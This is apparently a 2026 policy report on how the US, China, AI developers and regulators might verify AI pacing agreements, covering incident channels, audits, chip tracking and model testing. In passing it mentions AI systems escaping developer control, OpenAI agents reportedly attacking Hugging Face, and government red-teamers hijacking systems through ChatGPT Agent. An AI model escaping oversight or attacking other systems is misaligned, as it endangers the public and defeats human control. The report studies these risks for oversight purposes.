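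The US-China arrangement on reporting incidents comes closest to a formal agreement on anything like verification, but ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two sides issued separate statements and that the Chinese one was a single page with few details. The governments had not yet decided what counts as an incident or how quickly to report it.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the channel would only require the two sides to recognize that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Sun suggested named contacts, emergency procedures and a system for classifying incidents, so that each side could establish the facts early in a crisis.

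Experts in an unofficial US-China dialogue warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The country affected might then have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked it. A call from that government saying that an AI system had escaped its developer's control could prevent retaliation, if the affected country believed it.

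The record of earlier lines of communication is discouraging. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the question was whether the countries would use the channel effectively. They also point out that the channel gives no role to private companies, which run most of the systems likely to cause an incident.

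The channel is a very weak form of verification because the host decides what to report and can report only what it knows. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, so the US government could hardly have learned of the attack from OpenAI at that point. If a government learned of 70 percent of serious incidents at its companies and reported 60 percent of those, the other government would hear about 42 percent. It also would not know whether a month without reports meant that nothing had happened.

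Some reports would be easier to check than others. If an AI system broke into a foreign network, the victim might detect the intrusion and could compare its records with the report. If a model escaped its restrictions inside a laboratory but never reached the internet, nobody outside the laboratory would have similar evidence.

The talks may also give each side information that has little to do with safety. Chow reports that former US officials defended them partly because they could offer Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The prospect of such insight may win support in Washington, but it would give Beijing a reason to say less. The transparency-security trade-off therefore applies even when the host only has to talk.

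### "Joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both official statements support controls on AI, but neither names a verification mechanism.

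Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

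This rule would be much harder to verify than a limit on computing capacity. Satellite images and chip registries cannot show whether an officer approved a strike, and a military could change the software within minutes after an inspector leaves. Leaders can therefore endorse the rule without accepting any outside check, so their endorsement is weak evidence that they would let inspectors into a data center.

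### Amodei's three steps

Developers have been more specific than governments. In the September essay, Amodei proposed three steps toward slower AI development, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
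3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable, and wants governments to require it of other companies. Some forms of coordination in the second step would need government support because they raise legal problems.

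This proposal comes from an executive, but it is unusually strong because it names the mechanism and commits the company to it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access as permanent, but Amodei calls it "ongoing", and a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that embedded evaluators had started work. The essay proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors with no human slowing the process), and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, so the proposal does not extend to an agreement to stop all training.

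Embedded evaluators would be better than compute monitoring at verifying a speed limit on AI self-improvement, because compute monitoring is poor at detecting small experiments. Evaluators could see how much of the research was being done by AI systems and whether the company's staff still reviewed it.

Amodei is much less specific about what anyone would have to accept in the third step, saying only that governments should attempt it "to the extent this is possible". The November essay welcomes the incident channel and calls for international coordination with China, but also for "holding the line on export controls". In a separate paper on competition with China, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

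There is a reasonable case for combining chip controls with an agreement to pause. In Gan's model, a pause was never sustainable if the follower had as much compute as the leader, so chip controls could make a deal easier to enforce. But Gan gives both countries the same payoffs, while Beijing objects that the benefits would be unequal. Chip controls may therefore make the leader more confident in an agreement but give the follower less reason to sign it.

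### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control over the most advanced models:

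- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure problems get fixed

The accord names a mechanism in writing, but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the accord to reporters as only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal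 force.

Amodei's November essay says the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. This reading is generous, because an embedded evaluator would see far more than the third layer may require. An auditor might satisfy that layer by spending a few weeks with company documents and a private interface to the model, which is roughly the lowest level on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

The auditor's findings also go to a committee of the company's board. This can help directors discover what their staff have missed, but a foreign government could not rely on it. A Chinese verifier, for example, would have to trust an auditor who reported to an American company, and would have no obvious way to check the report.

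Nvidia accepted audits of AI models by signing, but it did not agree to change its chips, which would have to support many of the proposed location checks and signed reports. The four layers concern the companies that train and deploy models.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

Apart from the accord, other developers have mostly endorsed aims, such as slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on July 29 that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. It also describes a growing consensus among American developers that AI progress may soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of some of the world's largest AI companies also backed a slowdown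 after Amodei's September essay.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, wrote in July that "urgent action" was needed on risks that might arise as AI approached human-level generality. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls. xAI's clearest commitment is Elon Musk's signature on the accord.

Supporting a slowdown is different from accepting a particular verification mechanism. An executive may want every company to slow down but object to outsiders reading internal messages, or may welcome auditors but oppose a limit on training. The accord provides limited evidence that a company would accept auditors it has agreed to, but doesn't show whether it would support a slowdown.

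### The employees' statement

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling how fast AI advances once AI systems do much of the research. The statement had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and nearly 1,400 by mid-September.

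The signatories work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and other companies, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, names some of the most senior: Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

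Mowshowitz stresses that the statement asks for preparation and does not call for a slower pace now. Fortune describes the wording as careful and slightly vague. That wording probably helped to attract signatures, but it makes the statement weaker evidence of what its signatories would accept, because someone who wants chip registries and someone who would accept only voluntary audits could both sign it.

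Most of the signatories also cannot make commitments for their employers. Their support still matters because engineers would have to build the monitoring systems, answer inspectors' questions and report violations. A company whose staff want verification would find it harder to obstruct it quietly. Singer argues that verification tools are essential where trust is scarce, but cautions that the science is at an early stage and that the technical possibilities are not yet clear.

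### Chinese developers and joint expert work

Chinese developers have said less about particular mechanisms. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, sees a consensus on AI safety similar to the West's emerging in China, and cites Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek. Concern about safety makes an agreement more likely, but it does not show which checks DeepSeek would allow.

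In May 2024, at a summit hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The signatories agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by independent evaluators and their home governments. For Zhipu, the home government would be China's, and the phrase "as appropriate" lets each company decide when to consider the results.

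Experts from the two countries have gone further together. The November 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues, whose twelve authors include several Chinese researchers, considers how the two countries might do research on verification that both could trust. The paper is an unofficial signal, but it shows that Chinese and Western researchers can discuss verification in detail and publish the result, which would be harder if Beijing regarded the subject as off limits. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to work with public authorities and industry.

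IFP recommends that the two governments use the official dialogue to jointly write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Joint research would be easier for governments to accept than inspections, because a government can help test a device without agreeing to install it.

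The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has also discussed particular mechanisms, but its brief does not commit member states. Laws and the work of public testing institutes show what the European Union and the United Kingdom would accept better than speeches do, so that evidence belongs under revealed acceptance.

### Bargaining positions or settled refusals

Leicht and Singer think China's rejection of pacing probably reflects current geopolitics rather than a permanent stance. They expect it may change if Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

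Events in 2026 give this view some support. Washington did not confirm the AI dialogue in May but was proposing an alert system by September. Beijing went from not answering that proposal to announcing a channel within six days. Trump resisted calls for stronger regulation in mid-September, then signed an accord that included outside auditors before the end of the month.

Some of the refusals also seem to be part of a larger negotiation. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, discussed AI, trade and critical minerals at the same meetings. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip export controls were excluded, although Stanciuc describes them as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. A Chinese negotiator who hoped to get them included would have a reason to withhold agreement on verification for now, even if the inspections themselves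 were acceptable.

The opposite view is that both governments are describing lasting interests. China objected to technological monopolies in 2023 and was still objecting to American containment in 2026. Trump's belief that the leading nation wins leaves little room for a mutual slowdown while the United States is ahead. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consulting firm, told Lim and Kok that China considers America's "zero sum" attitude the main problem in their AI competition. He expects cooperation only on certain issues of common interest.

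The changes of position in 2026 also required hosts to give up very little. Under the incident channel, each government decides what to report, and under the accord, the auditors report to the company's own board. Accepting these arrangements is therefore weak evidence that a host would later accept foreign inspectors.

Public refusals cannot show whether a government's position is settled or a bargaining stance, because it has reason to refuse in either case. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that a bargaining government would refuse in public 80 percent of the time, while one with a settled position always would. A refusal then raises the chance that the position is settled only from 50 to 56 percent. Private documents, like the British cabinet papers that Coe and Vaynman used, would be better evidence, as would China's answer to an offer of reciprocal inspections that had no connection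 to chip controls.

The two governments' objections to a slowdown are probably sincere but dependent on circumstances. A serious accident, or a change in who is ahead, would probably change their positions more than a better offer from the other side. Their views on particular mechanisms are much less settled, because most of the public argument has been about whether to slow down. The clearest exception is Kratsios's rejection of centralized control by international bodies, which does not rule out bilateral checks.

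The table below shows each party's position, with the grade of the evidence in parentheses. A dash means that the statements above do not address the point, and does not indicate a refusal.

| Party | Reporting of incidents | Outside auditors or evaluators | Slowing development | Checks on chips and data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Agreed with China (parallel official statements) | Supports audits of US companies (voluntary written accord) | Opposed (official statements) | Rejects central control by international bodies; bilateral checks not addressed (official statement) |
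| Chinese government | Agreed with the US (parallel official statements) | Supports risk-based testing, with no foreign access offered (official plans) | Rejected Amodei's call (official statement) | — |
| Anthropic | Welcomes the US-China channel (executive) | Promised embedded evaluators and signed the accord (executive; voluntary written accord) | Supports pacing, opposes a pause (executive) | — |
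| OpenAI | — | Accepts outside auditors (voluntary written accord) | Has discussed the "need" to slow (executive) | — |
| Google and Google DeepMind | — | Accepts outside auditors (voluntary written accord) | Calls for urgent action on risks (executive) | — |
| Meta and xAI | — | Accept outside auditors (voluntary written accord) | — | — |
| Nvidia | — | Accepts outside auditors of AI models (voluntary written accord) | — | — |
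| Zhipu AI | — | Will consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" (voluntary written commitment) | — | — |
| Nearly 1,400 employees | — | — | Want tools that would make pacing possible (unofficial) | — |
| Shih and colleagues | — | Explore oversight-based verification (unofficial) | — | Explore infrastructure-based verification (unofficial) |

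## What governments and developers have required, allowed or refused

Governments already require or carry out several of the checks described earlier, such as tracing exported chips and testing unreleased models. Nearly all of these apply to a government's own companies or to foreign buyers of its technology. Companies can rarely refuse their own regulator, so their compliance shows only that they can tolerate a check.

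### The Chip Security Act

As of December 4, 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips but had not done so. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

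A House committee advanced the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), so passage looks likely, although negotiators can still drop an attached measure. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove a similar measure.

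The Chip Security Act would direct the U.S. Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring, but it leaves open how intrusive the checks would be. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several acceptable methods: audits at the buyer's site, regular certifications by American companies that control their own chips, and signals to a trusted server. Under that draft, an American cloud company might only have to certify its own chips, while a Malaysian one might have to admit auditors or install location software.

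A later version from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required a location mechanism before anyone exported, re-exported or transferred a chip abroad. A chip already running in a foreign data center would have needed one only if it changed hands or crossed a border. The rule would therefore have had little effect on older chips, which are also the hardest to register.

The act covers only chips that leave the United States. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and the act would give no foreign government the right to check it. For a rival, the act's main defect as a model for an agreement is that the US government would learn where other countries keep their American chips without disclosing anything about its own.

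In May 2026, the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a whistleblower program for chip smuggling (NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026)). The House had not yet acted on it. Such a program would encourage employees of foreign companies to report to the US government, with or without their own government's consent.

The chip industry's public position on tracking differs from what Nvidia reportedly told lawmakers. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical talks. Foster supports the bill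 and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But his account is quite credible because Nvidia later announced that it would itself impose location checks on some customers.

### China and the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. In its statement, the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It also mentioned US lawmakers' call for tracking features in exported chips (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

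Nvidia said in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". China could not easily confirm this because finished chips are hard to inspect.

The regulators offered little evidence about the H20, but they had some reason to be suspicious of American plans. Foster originally proposed both tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The second measure amounts to a kill switch. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. Nvidia replied that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products (OODA Loop's *Nvidia*), but this did not address what officials might do to shipments on their way to customers.

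After raising these questions, China began restricting foreign AI chips. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November, Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Faisal reports that by December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling its licensed H200 chips in China and was telling investors to expect no revenue there. In the previous quarter, however, it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips.

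China probably had other motives besides security. Beijing wants its domestic chip industry to grow, and claiming that American chips are unsafe helps Huawei sell more of its own. The summons also came about two weeks after Washington lifted a ban on H20 sales, when Chinese buyers were about to order the chips in large numbers. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to a location check that both countries designed and that applied to both.

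It is much better evidence about mechanisms that one side imposes than about mechanisms that both sides agree to. In an agreed system, Chinese engineers could inspect the design, and China would receive the same information about American chips as it gave about its own. Under the American proposals, China would get neither, and an American company would control the software. China would then find it hard to distinguish a feature that only reported which country a chip was in from one that could also switch the chip off.

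Imposed checks also give the host a reason to switch to chips that the checks don't cover. An American location check cannot reach a Huawei chip bought in place of an Nvidia chip. If Chinese buyers got 60 percent of their new compute from domestic suppliers, even a perfect check on American chips would cover only the other 40 percent. A verifier trying to measure China's compute might learn less after imposing the check than it could have learned from purchase records before.

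China continued to object in July 2026, when senators moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export measures to the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the other measures would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the third would restrict chipmaking equipment. The tracking that China was being asked to tolerate was therefore part of a package meant to deny it chips.

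### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as optional software. In late 2025, the company said customers could install it to monitor the health and inventory of their chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*). It could also indicate which country a chip was in.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. A new compliance chief will report to the chief executive and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The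 announcement came days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to answer senators' questions about smuggling.

So far, the software monitors just over 100,000 chips, which would be 0.5 percent of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 if each chip equaled one H100. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement. It also reports that CSET, a Georgetown research center, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to identify a country, but central Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are less than 20 miles apart.

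The software doesn't strictly contradict Nvidia's statement about kill switches, since reporting a chip's location is different from disabling it. But Nvidia can now make a check a condition of sale, so "optional" no longer accurately describes the software for many of its foreign customers. The software can also help the US government audit where chips have gone.

Customers may accept this if it gets them chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the software if that helped its customers get approval. He also worried that the new US rules were "vilifying an entire region". A company with no comparable alternative to Nvidia will accept a good deal of monitoring. China has a domestic alternative, though a weaker one, so it has less reason to accept the same terms.

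### Data centers and their customers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the US government had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export. A rule that took effect on November 19 narrowed this exception.

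Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. This measure combines a chip's speed with the number of digits it uses in each calculation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the working rate used earlier, that many could perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in a month, slightly below the level at which the strictest of the four proposed agreements would ban a training run.

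The rule checks who is using the compute but does not examine their workloads. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it counts linked data centers together, so a customer cannot stay under the limit simply by renting in several places. It also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement, but their suppliers must report the transactions. Data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

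To comply, a foreign data center has to know who its large customers are, and Nvidia may now be getting some of that information. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that neoclouds must disclose who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before they receive any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, an American company is collecting something close to a registry of who uses rented compute.

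The US government has placed similar duties on buyers inside China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets it approve some chip sales to China case by case, but the Chinese recipient must screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. H200 sales have since ended, which suggests that few buyers now operate under these terms, although the terms may not be the reason.

In February 2026, the US Commerce Department circulated a draft rule that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Foreign companies buying up to 100,000 chips would have needed government-to-government assurances, and larger buyers might have had to provide security guarantees or invest in American data centers. According to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial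 AI hardware export rule*, buyers would also have had to allow on-site inspections by US authorities.

The department withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason. A former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. No foreign government had to accept or refuse the inspections, so the episode shows only what some American officials were willing to ask of other governments.

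President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which is the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. These reports formed a small registry of the largest American clusters, which no foreign government could see. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

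The European Union collects information on much smaller sites, but for environmental reasons. Under its energy-efficiency rules, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report every year on their size, electricity and water use, waste heat and data traffic. Authorities publish totals and keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The rules exempt data centers used only for defense or civil protection.

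China also requires information about energy use before construction, through an energy-saving review of projects expected to use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year (an average of about 570 kilowatts). Its Cybersecurity Law requires providers of many online services to check their users' real identities and to assist the security authorities, so the government can probably find out who rents a domestic cluster.

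The European and Chinese energy thresholds both correspond to roughly 500 or 600 H100s. Satellites start to miss data centers smaller than about 10,000 H100s, so these governments already receive records of ordinary sites that a foreign verifier could not find by satellite. Sharing the records would require no new equipment. However, the records would not identify AI training, and a government could leave out a military cluster it wanted to hide.

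### The EU's powers over models

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority stronger legal access to models than any of the voluntary arrangements described earlier. It sets extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

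The European Commission can demand documents and other information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a private interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

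Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The enforcement powers are new, and a right to demand source code is weaker evidence of acceptability than an inspection in which a company has handed it over.

These powers also cover foreign developers, so an American or Chinese company that offers a large model in Europe has to answer to the Commission. Some hosts therefore accept checks by a government other than their own in exchange for access to a large market. A company can avoid them by staying out of Europe, and the Commission probably could not check a model that it used only inside its own offices elsewhere. The Act also excludes AI used solely for military or national-security purposes, the uses that would matter most to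 a rival state.

In 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a voluntary code on complying with the Act, while xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law. A year later, Meta signed the White House accord, which includes outside auditors. The two decisions are consistent if Meta objects less to being audited than to a foreign regulator deciding what the auditors look for.

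### Government testing in the United States and Britain

American developers have let two governments test their models before release. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

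In 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found a way to take control of systems that ChatGPT Agent could reach, with a success rate of about 50 percent. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Companies have a practical reason to cooperate with such testing because they get free help from skilled attackers. They would be much less willing to accept a treaty inspector who reported the same flaws to a rival government.

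The British institute is relevant to acceptability because American companies gave it, a foreign state's body, their unreleased models even though no British law required them to. The companies chose the models and could end the cooperation, so the arrangement shows that a foreign government can test a model without the company losing control of it. But Britain is a close ally that shares intelligence with the United States, and Anthropic or OpenAI might not give a Chinese institute the same access.

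A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety procedures, report critical incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries include unreleased models, which most rules about public products don't cover. The law doesn't give the state the right to test models.

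The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from late 2026, would be much more intrusive because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has already accepted evaluators from METR, a nonprofit, but it chose METR and can end the access. Under the draft, it could neither choose the evaluators nor end their access. Even if Congress passed the bill, the evaluators would answer to the US government, and a foreign state would learn only what that government chose to share.

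### Registration and testing in China

Since August 2023, China has required AI providers to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if their public services could influence opinion or mobilize people. Officials can also inspect these providers and ask for details of their training data and algorithms. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services.

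To test a model under official guidance from February 2024, a developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, draws at least 1,000 at random, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of those. The developer also has to show that the model refuses most questions it should refuse without refusing too many harmless ones. In July 2024, the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Chinese AI company who described officials auditing its model in the company's conference room.

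Chinese developers are therefore used to inspectors and to tests before release, perhaps more so than American ones. But the tests focus on matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy, not on whether a model could help build a weapon or escape human control. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so they could exclude a military model or one used only to speed up a company's research.

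Foreign governments can see the published list of registered services but not the test results. However, several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreign governments can learn more by testing those models themselves. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it could download and run on its own computers. American officials therefore have deeper access to DeepSeek's released models than Chinese officials have to OpenAI's best ones.

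DeepSeek publishes its model weights as a business decision, which does not imply consent to inspection. It chooses what to publish and when, and keeps its unreleased models, training records and internal logs private. Publishing the weights still weakens a common objection to access, that a foreign examiner would steal them, although a developer might still worry about the examiner seeing its next model.

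### Competitors testing each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for dangerous tendencies and published the results. Each ran its own tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. In 2026, the two companies reportedly came close to agreeing on further mutual testing.

The 2025 exercise is a useful precedent because the two companies compete for the same customers, and each tested the other's models and allowed its own to be tested. They limited what they exposed by using released models through an ordinary interface. A state using the same method would learn about public products but almost nothing about secret training. Both companies were also subject to American law, so either could have sued if the other had misused what it learned.

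### Home governments, allies and rivals

The table below shows who can check whom under the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who is checked | By whom | What a foreign state sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Holders of exported American chips | US Commerce Department | Nothing about chips in the United States | Not yet law |
| Fleet Intelligence requirement | Neoclouds outside the United States | Nvidia | The US can use it to audit foreign sites | Announced, with no start date |
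| Remote-access rule | Data centers abroad with large Chinese customers | US Commerce Department | The US learns about foreign data centers and their customers | In force |
| EU energy reporting | Data centers of at least 500 kilowatts | EU and national authorities | Published totals | In force |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer large models in Europe | European Commission | The EU can examine American and Chinese models | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
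| US and UK testing | Developers that volunteer | Government institutes | Britain has tested unreleased American models | Voluntary |
| SAFE AI Act | AI companies in the United States | US government evaluators | Only what Washington shares | Draft |
| Chinese registration | Public AI services in China | Chinese regulators | The list of registered services | In force |
| Anthropic–OpenAI testing | Each company | The other company | Published results | Done once, in 2025 |

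Developers have given their own governments access that they have never publicly offered to a rival government. Chinese developers give Chinese officials access, and American developers give unreleased models to American and British testers. None of these arrangements lets American or Chinese officials examine the other country's unreleased models.

This pattern arises because a company can take its own government to court and an ally has a relationship to protect, while a rival might use the same information to win a race or a war. Hosts therefore object mostly to the verifier and only partly to the mechanism. Replacing a British examiner with a Chinese one may matter more to the host than moving the examiner from a private interface to a company's internal logs.

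Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have offered the other reciprocal access to models or data centers, so the record doesn't prove that either would refuse it. The United States and the Soviet Union also had no tradition of admitting each other's weapons inspectors before they negotiated an agreement to do so. The American and Chinese refusals so far have been narrower. China has resisted American control over its chips, and the United States has rejected oversight by international bodies.

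US conduct is in tension with that second refusal. Five months after Kratsios rejected "centralized control" at the UN, the Commerce Department was drafting a rule under which the US government would have decided who in the world could build a large data center. The two positions are consistent only if the US objects just to control by others. A Chinese negotiator could fairly point this out and ask why Washington wants a registry of foreign clusters after abolishing its own.

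China's conduct matches its words more closely. Its official plans support testing and national sovereignty, and it tests models at home while keeping the results from foreign officials. Its complaint about the H20 chip is less consistent. Beijing objected to a foreign government tracking chips in China, yet it expects its own authorities to be able to identify the users of Chinese networks. It evidently accepts monitoring of computing in principle, and would want an agreement to give it a say in who does the monitoring.

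## Combinations of mechanisms and the assurance each could give

Satellites cannot show what a chip computes, and a device inside a declared data center cannot detect an undeclared data center, so most proposals combine several mechanisms. The four packages below run from least to most intrusive, and each includes the checks in the one before it. Proposals do not always fit a single package.

### Package 1: outside monitoring and incident notices

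In the least intrusive package, each state watches the other's data centers by satellite and notifies the other of serious AI incidents. This could start almost immediately, because the satellites are already in orbit and the United States and China announced an incident channel in September 2026. A verifier could use the package to check rules about large, visible things, such as a freeze on building data centers above 100 megawatts, but not a ban on training a particular kind of model.

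Limits on power would be easier to check this way than limits on computing capacity. In November, the research group Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Huawei's Horinger site from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, a cut of 9 percent (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). It cut its forecast of the site's later capacity by 16 percent, even though its forecast of the power supply rose slightly. Epoch AI had changed its estimates of which Huawei chips the site would hold, and the type of chip can't be checked from orbit.

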